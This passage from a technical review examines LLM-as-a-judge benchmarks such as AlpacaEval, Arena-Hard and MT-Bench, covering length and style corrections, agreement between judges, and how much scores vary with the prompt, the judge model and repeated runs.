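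The software chooses the weights b₀ to b₅ that give the best predictions. The result is R², the share of the variation in the verdicts that the formula accounts for. It is 100% if the verdicts follow exactly from the five scores and near 0% if the scores are useless for predicting them. The researchers also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and kept the better result. The remaining share was unexplained:

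| Judge | Unexplained variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

The paper treats the unexplained part as a failure to follow the rubric. Some of it may instead come from judges following the prompt, which asked them to consider how much each criterion should matter for the type of question. A judge that did so might give correctness more weight for a sorting program and style more weight for a speech, and a single formula for all questions would predict its verdicts badly. This is unlikely to explain a figure of 90%, but it could account for much of GPT-4o mini's 26%. All four judges are also small or old, so the table doesn't show how well a leading 2026 model would do.

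Scores for most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93, so asking for five scores gave little more information than asking for one. Conciseness was an exception, but it had almost no influence on the overall verdict.

After the researchers converted the verdicts into Arena-Hard's model scores, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the differences in those scores. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion makes a noisy process look precise. Some of the improvement is the usual effect of averaging. But because the criteria rise and fall together, a developer can't tell from the final score whether a model came first for being correct or for making a good general impression.

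### When judges agree with each other

Developers sometimes check a judge by comparing its scores with those of other judges. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, argue that agreement between judges can be shallow, because they may all be responding to the same polish.

The study used 100 writing tasks from the WritingBench benchmark, half in English and half in Chinese, and collected answers from 32 models. Eight were base models without chatbot training, 13 had ordinary chatbot training and 11 were reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every answer from 1 to 10 on WritingBench's criteria for the task. They repeated this at 11 temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

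The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.99. Their scores for single answers agreed less, with a Pearson correlation of 0.72. A stricter measure, which also drops when one judge gives higher scores than the others, was 0.67.

A gap like this is normal when each model's score is an average over 100 tasks. The models were also very easy to rank, with average scores from 1.2 for a base model to 7.8 for DeepSeek-R1. The 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that the judges could rank 32 good models.

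Song and colleagues also found that judges agreed less about better models, with an average correlation of 0.81 for base models and 0.76 for reasoning models. They suggest that judges rely on surface features when they find no obvious flaws. A simpler explanation is that good answers all get similar scores, which lowers the correlation even if the judges are just as careful. The judges agreed least about the weakest model, which doesn't fit the pattern.

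### Rubrics based on domain knowledge

To test how deep the agreement went, Song and colleagues made each judge prepare before scoring. Their method, called MERG, has four stages:

1. The judge writes down what it knows about the task, including the conventions of the genre and common mistakes.
2. It lists biases that might affect it, such as a weakness for confident writing, and ways to avoid them.
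3. It writes a rubric with five criteria for this task, and describes what would earn a 2, 5, 8 or 10 on each.
4. It scores the answer on each criterion, quotes evidence from the text and checks itself for the biases it listed.

For a Gothic horror story, WritingBench's criteria included suspense, coherence and grammar. MERG produced criteria such as "Psychological Ambiguity" and "Restraint in Revelation".

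The judges then agreed less. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for answers from DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for those from Qwen3-235B. The researchers conclude that the earlier agreement had depended heavily on surface features, and that domain knowledge revealed real differences of judgment.

The best example is an investor pitch for a Chinese tutoring company. With the ordinary criteria, Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3. Both praised its professional presentation but missed that a 2021 policy had banned the company's business model. After the preparation, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, partly because the financial projections contradicted each other. Gemini still gave 9.9. The judges disagreed here because two of them found real faults that Gemini had missed.

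In other cases the preparation led to agreement. All three judges noticed that the overseas figures in a financial report on a games company were invented, and they gave scores between 4.5 and 4.7.

A few examples can't establish what caused the overall drop in agreement, though. Even careful judges will agree less if they use different rubrics. MERG gave the judges more knowledge and different rubrics at the same time, so either could have lowered the agreement.

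The researchers' own follow-up points to the rubrics. They varied how much the judges shared:

| What the judges share | Correlation, DeepSeek-R1 answers | Correlation, Qwen3-235B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each writes its own rubric | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The names of five criteria | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A full rubric written by Claude (Gemini and GPT only) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| One stored rubric for every run | 0.59 | 0.59 |

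The judges shared only the names content, style, structure, language and creativity, and each still wrote its own descriptions of them. Sharing the names raised the average correlation from 0.24 to 0.62. Song and colleagues attribute 62% of the agreement to the shared structure, because the increase of 0.38 is about 62% of the final 0.62.

They see this as a sign that much of the agreement between judges is artificial. But the new correlations of 0.54 and 0.70 are close to the original 0.64 and 0.67. If domain knowledge had exposed deep differences between the judges, five generic headings shouldn't have removed most of those differences. It seems more likely that the judges had been scoring different things.

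Lower agreement between judges can mean that they are less accurate. If two judges measure the same quality and make independent errors, the correlation between their scores is the product of each one's correlation with the true quality. For two equally accurate judges, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that each has a correlation of 0.80 with the true quality, while 0.24 would mean only 0.49. Song and colleagues' interpretation requires the original judges to have shared many errors. The tutoring pitch shows that this is possible, but the correlations alone can't prove it.

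Human ratings of the same answers could show which method is more accurate. If experts' scores were closer to those of the prepared judges, MERG would be an improvement despite the lower agreement. The study had no such ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't say which method is better on this measure. The ordinary criteria have at least some human support, since Song and colleagues cite 87% agreement with people for WritingBench, although polish may impress people too.

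The only evidence that MERG gives better scores is a preliminary training experiment. One small model learned from preferences produced by the ordinary method, and another learned from preferences produced by MERG. The first model's quality began to decline after 400 steps, and the second's after 1,200. The experiment had no human ratings, so it isn't clear that people would have noticed the same difference.

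Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The correlations for independent rubrics are 0.43 and 0.53 in the main experiment but 0.22 and 0.25 in the follow-up. The paper reports that MERG raised agreement by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing and lowered it by only 0.06 in literature, with finance and politics in between. Those changes are hard to reconcile with an overall drop of 0.18 at the same temperature. The follow-up covered answers from only two of the 32 models, so the 62% in particular needs confirmation.

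### Is a preference for style a mistake?

MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are supposed to predict which answers people prefer, and people like detailed, well-formatted answers too. A judge that ignored presentation completely would predict their votes less accurately. On this view, some of what Feuer and colleagues call bias helps the judge match human preferences.

Better presentation and conversational skill can greatly raise a chatbot's score even when its knowledge barely improves. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on only about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on the knowledge test MMLU rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They say the model had learned "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)". But the base model often repeated itself instead of answering, so "style" here includes basic skills a chatbot needs, such as answering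 the question.

A judge's preference for length or style can be defended as reflecting human taste only if it is as strong as people's. Suppose two answers are equally correct, and people choose the longer one 60% of the time while the judge chooses it 75% of the time. Of the judge's 25 points above an even split, 10 reflect human taste and 15 are its own bias. Most of the experiments on style and length measured only the judge, so they can't separate the two. Position bias and self-preference can't be defended this way, because an answer doesn't become more useful by appearing first or by resembling the judge's own writing.

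People may also reward polish because they can't check the facts. An investor who knew nothing about Chinese education policy might have rated the tutoring pitch as highly as Gemini did. A judge that predicted this investor's vote perfectly would be a good model of human preference but a poor source of investment advice. Whether to adjust scores for length and formatting therefore depends on what a developer wants to know. The adjustment can remove an unfair advantage, but it can also remove something users value.

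## Correcting scores for length and formatting

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard wait until after the judging to correct for a judge's bias toward long or heavily formatted answers. Both fit a regression, a formula that predicts verdicts from several factors at once, then remove the part that comes from presentation. AlpacaEval corrects only for length, while Arena-Hard also corrects for headers, bold text and lists.

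### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval originally didn't correct for length, because people in its data had preferred longer answers, as the judge did. But once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

A single instruction about how much detail to give could greatly change a model's score. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, to answer with as much detail as possible, and these answers beat its ordinary ones 64.3% of the time. When they asked it to be concise, it won only 22.9% of the time.

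Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were always the same length. The regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers model m to the baseline b on instruction x:

P(m beats b on x) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns any number t into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other symbols are:

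- **θₘ and θ_b:** the general strength of the model and the baseline
- **d:** the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's
- **s:** the standard deviation of d, a measure of how much the length differences vary
- **φₘ:** how much length affects the verdicts on this model
- **γₓ:** how difficult the instruction is for the baseline
- **ψₘ and ψ_b:** how strongly that difficulty affects each of the two models

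The tanh function keeps the length difference between −1 and 1, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. After fitting the formula, AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all 805 instructions:

Corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Suppose a model's strength is 0.2 above the baseline's, φₘ is 0.5, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.5 × tanh(1) = 0.38. If we leave out difficulty, the formula predicts a win rate of logistic(0.58), or 64%, compared with logistic(0.2), or 55%, at equal length.

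AlpacaEval estimates the difficulty of the instructions once, from all the models together, and fits everything else separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. A model compared with itself still gets exactly 50%.

The correction made scores much less sensitive to requests for longer or shorter answers. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the raw win rate in percent and the second is the corrected one:

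| Model | Asked to be concise | Ordinary answers | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

Corrected scores are still somewhat sensitive to how much detail a model is asked to give. Claude 2.1's corrected score was five points below the June 2023 GPT-4's with ordinary answers, but asking Claude for more detail closed the gap. The detailed answers may have been better, or the formula may have removed only part of the judge's preference for length.

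The correction moved the June 2023 GPT-4 up 20 places on the leaderboard. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, which gave answers more than twice as long as GPT-4's, had scored 34.9% to GPT-4's 15.8%. After the correction, the Snorkel model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for that difference was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

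Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters and leaving its good ones intact. Every loss would then involve a very short answer, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict that the model would do well at equal length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers and got a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%.

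They therefore added a small penalty for large values of φₘ, which makes the regression attribute as much as possible to the model and only the rest to length. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference was more resistant to the manipulation, which gained only 3.6 points, but its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.96.

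### Arena-Hard's style control

Style control began as a correction for human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model behind Chatbot Arena's ratings, and Li and colleagues then did the same for Arena-Hard's judge. The formula is:

P(A beats B) = logistic[(β_A − β_B) + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄]

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each w is that feature's weight. Without the last four terms, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The software finds the strengths and weights that best fit the verdicts, and the leaderboard uses only the strengths.

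The four features are the length in tokens and the density of headers, bold text and lists. Density means the number per token, so a long answer doesn't count as heavily formatted just because it has room for more headers. Chatbot Arena's original version used plain counts. For each feature f, the difference is:

z = normalized value of (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

The normalization puts the features on a common scale so that their weights are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20 / 1,020 = 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20 / 60 = 0.33.

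AlpacaEval's formula treats these two pairs alike because both differ by 20 tokens. If the standard deviation were 200 tokens, both would get tanh(0.1), or about 0.10. Li and colleagues chose the relative version because 20 extra tokens hardly matter in the first pair but double the answer's length in the second. The relative version has odd cases too, such as giving answers of one and three tokens the same difference, 0.5, as answers of 500 and 1,500.

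In the human votes, length mattered far more than formatting. Its weight was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, evidently because long answers tend to contain more lists. When the formula included all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

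### Telling a model to change its style

To test whether style control prevents manipulation, Li and colleagues gave three models extra instructions. They asked for as much detail as possible, as much markdown as possible, no markdown, or a chatty manner. (Markdown is the set of simple codes that chatbots use to produce headers, bold text and lists.) GPT-4 Turbo then judged the answers. In this table, the first score in each cell is the ordinary one and the second is the score with style control:

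| Extra instruction | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 → 41.7 | 78.6 → 75.5 | 23.1 → 33.2 |
| More detail | 53.5 → 39.8 | 80.0 → 71.2 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
| More markdown | 44.9 → 34.9 | 74.5 → 69.3 | 22.0 → 27.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 → 39.9 | 61.7 → 62.5 | 18.0 → 30.4 |
| Chatty | 44.3 → 39.5 | 68.2 → 61.5 | 17.1 → 27.3 |

Asking Llama for more detail raised its ordinary score by nine points. With style control, the detailed version scored slightly below the original. None of the twelve altered versions beat its original after the adjustment, and Li and colleagues concluded that developers can't game the adjusted scores by changing length or markdown. (Llama's ordinary score of 44.5 is well below the 55.7 on the paper's own leaderboard, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

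The conclusion holds for these instructions, but the adjusted scores still varied a lot. The gap between Gemini's best and worst versions shrank only from 18.3 points to 14.0. Its chatty version was 10.4 points behind the original before the adjustment and 14.0 behind after it. Style control measures length but not chattiness, and the chatty answers were longer.

The adjustment also took ten points from Llama's markdown version, even though the extra markdown had raised its ordinary score by only 0.4. This version was about as long as the original but had three times the density of headers and more than twice the density of bold text. The scores fit two explanations. The instruction may have made the content worse, with the judge's bias toward markdown hiding the decline. Or the extra markdown may not have influenced the judge in these answers, and the formula deducted points for an advantage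 that the model never had.

### Matching an adjusted human ranking

Li and colleagues also applied style control to human votes on Chatbot Arena's hard English prompts, then compared Arena-Hard with the resulting ranking of 20 models. Applying style control to Arena-Hard as well raised its confidence agreement with that ranking from 94.4% to 98.6%, and its Spearman correlation from 94.9% to 98.6%.

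The 94.4% comes from comparing an unadjusted judge with adjusted votes, so it is a rather unfair starting point. Leaving both unadjusted also gave a confidence agreement of 98.6%. Kendall's tau shows a clearer improvement. Converted into the number of model pairs that the judge and the voters put in opposite orders, out of 190, the results are:

| Judge's ranking | Human ranking | Confidence agreement | Pairs in opposite orders |
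|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Unadjusted | 98.6% | 12 |
| Unadjusted | Adjusted | 94.4% | 14 |
| Adjusted | Adjusted | 98.6% | 6 |

This suggests that the judge and the voters agree more about what remains after the adjustment. But an adjusted ranking estimates which model people would choose if all answers had the same length and formatting. That may suit a developer who wants to know whether new training improved the content of a model's answers. A developer who wants to predict real votes needs to compare an adjusted judge with unadjusted votes, a comparison the paper doesn't report.

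AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 comes from that kind of comparison, since Dubois and colleagues corrected only the judge. Removing the whole effect of length can improve predictions of human votes even if people like long answers too. In the earlier example, people chose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the judge chose it 75% of the time. A full correction brings the judge down to 50%, so its error goes from 15 points too high to 10 points too low. If people chose the longer answer 70% of the time, the same correction would make the prediction worse.

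### When better answers are longer

A judge that rewards only useful advice will still usually pick the longer answer, such as the one with the heat warning in the shirt example. A regression will then give length a positive weight and lower the scores of models that give more advice. With only the verdicts and word counts, the regression can't distinguish this judge from one that favors long answers for their length alone.

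LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps can make an answer both longer and better. The team called style control a first step and hoped to run randomized trials, which could vary length or markdown independently of quality.

Adding more features doesn't necessarily improve the correction. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. The apparent effect of bold text depended on which other features were in the formula. In an otherwise even match, a lead of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with a win rate of about 56% when bold was the only feature. This fell to 54% when the formula also included headers, lists, emojis and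 code blocks, and to 53% when length and language were added.

The most stable language feature was variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words. Its effect was slightly larger than that of bold text, at about 54%, and it was almost unrelated to length. Arena-Hard's style control doesn't include it. But a varied vocabulary could be mere polish or a sign that the answer covers more material, so correcting for it might remove a bias or some of the quality the benchmark is supposed to measure.

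The choice of features to correct for strongly affects the ranking. Correcting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third to 24th. Correcting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. Yet comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted rankings measured capability better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which seems sensible because nobody knows how much of each adjustment removes bias.

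### Tone, links and self-preference

The original style control also left out friendliness. In 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emojis and tone to the adjustment for human votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers, which were enthusiastic and highly encouraging, beat neutral answers 64% of the time and negative answers 78% of the time.

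After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The categories don't separate flattery from ordinary friendliness, so an answer that praises a foolish plan and one that kindly explains its flaws could both count as positive. Like the earlier analysis, this one uses only observed votes, so it can't rule out that the cheerful answers were also better.

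Arena-Hard's four features cover only part of what Feuer and colleagues meant by style when they argued that judges put style before facts, since their definition included friendly, varied wording. The features also leave out links. According to *From Lists to Emojis*, models that predict people's preferences can favor links and emojis as well as lists and bold text, and chatbots can exploit this to rise on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena.

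Correcting for length also does little about a judge's preference for its own answers or those of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) measured this preference by comparing judges' scores with scores from people. The judges did give longer answers higher scores, but adding length to the formula barely changed the estimates of self-preference. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the coefficient on judges' preference for models from their own family rose from 0.270 to 0.301 as the researchers added controls for quality and other features.

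Some features affect only people. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes another ranking based on human votes, corrects for loading time as well as length and markdown. A slow answer may annoy a voter, but loading time doesn't affect a judge model because it reads stored text.

### One weight for all models and questions

AlpacaEval fits a separate length weight for each model and applies it to every instruction. Arena-Hard shares its style weights across all models and questions. Shared weights draw on more data, and a single developer can't shift them much, but they will be wrong for some answers if the effect of style varies.

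Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether formatting features had different effects in combination, such as bold text in an answer that already had headers. None of the ten pairs of features showed a clear difference, which gives some support to a simple formula that treats each feature separately. But bold text had a much smaller effect in conversations with several turns. The number of turns may not be the cause, because users decide whether to continue a conversation.

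The effect of tone also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time on Chatbot Arena, and Arena attributes this to users who asked the chatbot to "roast" them. A single weight for negativity would penalize a chatbot for doing what those users wanted. Arena also found that style had different effects for models that search the web than in ordinary chat. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the unadjusted Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search in August 2025 while it studied the difference.

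Arena-Hard v2.0 still uses style control, and Yorke notes that its documentation lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official setup. Yorke applied style control to GPT-4.1's verdicts on GPT-4.1 mini, fitting them together with the published verdicts on 27 other models. The adjusted score was 48.0%, close to the published 48.6%. Because all the models in the fit share the same style weights, each adjusted score depends partly on which other models are included.

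The weights also depend on the judge, which makes it hard to tell how much of a disagreement between judges comes from style. When Yorke used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4.1, the tested model's raw score fell by 3.97 points. After a separate style adjustment for each judge, the difference was 1.95 points. Each adjustment accounts for that judge's own reaction to length and formatting, so the two scores are corrected differently and the smaller difference doesn't show that style explains half of the disagreement. Using the same weights for both judges doesn't solve the problem, because the formula then subtracts the same amount from each score and leaves the difference unchanged.

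## How far results depend on wording, judge model and repeated runs

A benchmark score can change even if the tested model's answers stay the same. A developer may reword the judge prompt or switch to another judge model, and the same judge may give different verdicts on a second run. To measure the effect of a new prompt or judge, researchers first need to know how much verdicts vary between runs when both stay the same.

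Yorke measured how much Arena-Hard v2.0 results depend on the wording of the judge prompt. GPT-4.1 compared stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini with those of the baseline, o3-mini, on the 500 hard prompts. In October 2026, Yorke tried eight versions of the judge prompt, ran each at least twice, and counted only the changes beyond those between identical runs.

### Identical runs

GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in three same-day runs with Arena-Hard's usual judge prompt. A score of 50 means that the two models are equal. The scores differed by at most 1.2 points, but on average 21.2% of the test prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) between runs.

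Most of these changes canceled out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini. Only 2.0% of prompts switched from a win for one model to a win for the other. The scoring rule also makes outcomes rather sensitive, because Yorke averaged the verdicts from the two answer orders, so a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other counted as a win. Counting such cases as ties lowered the disagreement to 19.3%.

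Yorke chose these two models because their published result was close to 50%, which raises the number of changes. The outcome changed in 43.4% of reruns when the original verdict was an exact tie, compared with about 5% when it was a strong preference for one answer. A test of two very unequal models would probably show far fewer changes.

All these runs used the same dated version of GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick the most probable token at every step. The text can still vary between runs because a company's servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can affect how the hardware rounds its calculations. A tiny difference can change one token, which then affects the rest of the text. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, whom Yorke cites, found no variation at temperature zero in judges they ran on their own machines.

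The length of the judge's reply may matter too. When Yorke asked for only the verdict label, reruns changed just 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes, perhaps because two runs have few chances to differ when the reply is short.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found lower rates with four other judges. Each graded stored answers from ten models ten times at temperature zero. The first three columns of figures show how often two runs disagreed, and the last shows the average MT-Bench score that the judge gave:

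| Judge | Arena-Hard v0.1 verdict | AlpacaEval verdict | Better of two models on an MT-Bench question | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.7% | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not available | 14.7% | 7.64 |

Yorke's rate was probably higher partly because each outcome combined two verdicts and the two models were closely matched. Ayyagari compared fairly recent models with Arena-Hard's old baseline, the March 2023 GPT-4, so more of the comparisons probably had a clear winner. In a pilot with two Gemini models, Haiku changed 2.9% of its verdicts, about 22 times its rate in the main test. But the pilot also used a different output format, which may explain some of the difference.

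With Gemini as the judge, these changes had little effect on the overall ranking, and the same five models came top in all ten Arena-Hard runs. With Sonnet 4.5, the top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but two models were so close around fifth place that its top five differed in at least 36% of the pairs. Yorke repeated the same run three times, and the results would have put GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

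Rerunning the judge doesn't make up for having too few prompts. Ayyagari found that six of the nine pairs of neighboring models in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate. Averaging out the variation between runs still left six pairs too close to call, because a different set of prompts could have changed their order.

Repeated runs matter more to a developer who uses single verdicts, for example to find prompts on which a new model got worse. One of Yorke's prompts was a programming task with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed them all, but in May the judge, GPT-4.1, rated the failing program the clear winner. In August, with the same prompt, it chose the program that passed. Both runs used an undated model name, so an update to GPT-4.1 could also explain the reversal.

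### Changing the judge prompt

Yorke's eight versions of the judge prompt combine three choices. Each version used either Arena-Hard's criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, and required either reasoning before the verdict or the label alone. Some versions also stated that the user's prompt was a coding task.

To find the effect of a new version, Yorke compared its outcomes with those of the usual prompt, then subtracted the average disagreement between identical runs of the two versions. For the label-only version:

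41.6% − (21.2% + 5.6%) / 2 = 28.2 percentage points

The results for four of the new versions were:

| Version | Different outcomes | Disagreement between its own runs | Excess, in points | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding statement added | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 | +0.47 |
| Accuracy first | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 | −0.49 |
| Label only | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 | −4.09 |
| Accuracy first, label only | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 | −3.96 |

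The accuracy-first version replaced nearly all of Arena-Hard's criteria, but a rerun alone would produce about three quarters of the changes in outcomes. Asking the judge for only the label had a much larger effect and raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%.

The excess also rises when a new version is merely more consistent. Suppose the usual prompt gives a win in 60% of runs and a tie in 40%, while the new one always gives a win. The two versions disagree 40% of the time, and the average disagreement between identical runs is 24%, so the excess is 16 points even though both usually give a win. The label-only version still had an excess of 20.5 points when measured against the usual prompt's disagreement alone, so greater consistency can't explain most of the effect.

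The coding statement was true for 253 prompts and false for the other 247, which were about mathematics. Its excess was 5.5 points on the mathematics prompts and 2.2 points on the coding prompts, where the error margin included zero. The statement therefore made little or no difference when it described the task accurately.

Yorke had no human verdicts, so these results don't show which prompt is best. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with human labels on four datasets, using every combination of 25 open-weight models and 15 prompting methods. Average accuracy ranged from 50% to 84% across the models, but only from 61% to 68% across the prompting methods. The range across models is wider partly because some of them were very weak. A short prompt ranked the models in almost the same order as the average of all 15 methods (Spearman correlation 0.983).

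In a separate test, Arena-Hard's long prompt did slightly worse than the short one, with an average accuracy of 64.8% against 66.2%. The long prompt was more accurate on votes from MT-Bench (72.1% against 70.7%) but less accurate on examples designed to mislead judges (46.2% against 53.5%). The pattern was the same with GPT-4o as the judge. The labels recorded which answer followed the instructions better, while Arena-Hard's prompt also rewards qualities such as creativity, so it may be better suited to predicting general preferences.

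A wording that helps one judge can hurt another. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues had GPT-4 check short factual answers against a reference. Its kappa with human verdicts was 0.518 with instructions alone and 0.627 with examples. Kappa rose to 0.725 when they also told GPT-4 not to "overthink", but the same advice made GPT-3.5 much worse. The names given to the assistants can also affect a judge's verdicts, as they did for Claude-v1.

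### When detailed criteria help

In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2025), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested how much detail a judge prompt needs. One prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. Another named a criterion, such as "logicality". The most detailed prompt also defined the criterion and described what would earn each score.

GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.414 to 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion, then only to 0.469 with the full description. The description helped the small Llama 3 8B more, raising its correlation from 0.294 to 0.352, but Phi-3's correlation fell from 0.367 to 0.334.

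The description helped most with unusual or demanding tasks. Averaged over the models, it raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one set of stories and from 0.349 to 0.392 on step-by-step reasoning, but only from 0.369 to 0.376 on news summaries. The judges' training presumably covered what a fluent summary looks like, but not what those raters meant by a surprising story. Details can also lower the correlation, which fell from 0.444 to 0.339 for insightfulness.

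A rubric that describes good work doesn't give a judge the ability to check it. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen 3 4B, a small model, different rubrics for different kinds of questions. On safety questions, a rubric that defined exactly what counts as a proper refusal raised the model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while using its built-in reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy to 87.7%. On reasoning questions, the rubric raised accuracy only from 77.1% to 78.5%, while built-in reasoning raised it to 96.1%.

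Longer instructions can also make a judge stricter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark answers to 600 difficult questions as correct or incorrect. The judges saw the right answers and were 96.5% accurate on average. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of their mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

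That drop, from 81.3% to 52.4%, amounts to about six answers in 600. A judge with average accuracy makes about 21 mistakes in 600, so it would pass about 17 wrong answers at the higher rate and 11 at the lower. The researchers also settled most of the labels by a vote of the judges, which may make the judges look more accurate than they are.

### Rating scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models rate sentences for toxicity and sentiment on scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They then converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale and compared it with the average human rating.

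Changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. Most of the difference came from the scale with zero in the middle. If a judge gives a harmless sentence a 0, meaning "neutral", converting that score to a 7-point scale turns it into a 4, which means moderately toxic. Without the zero-centered scale, the average difference between scales was 0.07 points. Longer prompts that explained the numbers also reduced the differences.

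Sentiment ratings hardly depended on the scale, probably because zero is a natural midpoint between negative and positive. MT-Bench doesn't explain its scale of 1 to 10, but that scale has no misleading zero.

### Changing the judge model

Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved Yorke's score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes, about twice as many as rerunning GPT-4.1 did. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% of the outcomes and gave GPT-4.1 mini a clearly lower score. Kappa was 0.435 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini and 0.549 between GPT-4.1 and Claude, compared with 0.763 between identical GPT-4.1 runs. Yorke tested each replacement only once, in May, with somewhat different settings, so the judge model may not account for all of the difference.

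Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the choice of model the main source of variation. The evidence is clearest in their correctness test, where judges that differed only in the model disagreed on the 47 most ambiguous answers 36.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% for judges that differed only in the detail of the prompt. It is less clear for the ratings. Changing the scale moved the average by 0.13 points, partly because one scale had zero in the middle, and changing the model moved it by 0.11. Each model also tended to rate both toxicity and sentiment either too high or too low.

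No judge was best throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on the two seven-point scales but came eighth or lower on the 0-to-100 scale. Liu, Shi and colleagues did find a stable ranking, but their models ranged from near chance to 84% accuracy, so even an imperfect test could put them in roughly the right order. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ten models were much closer together.

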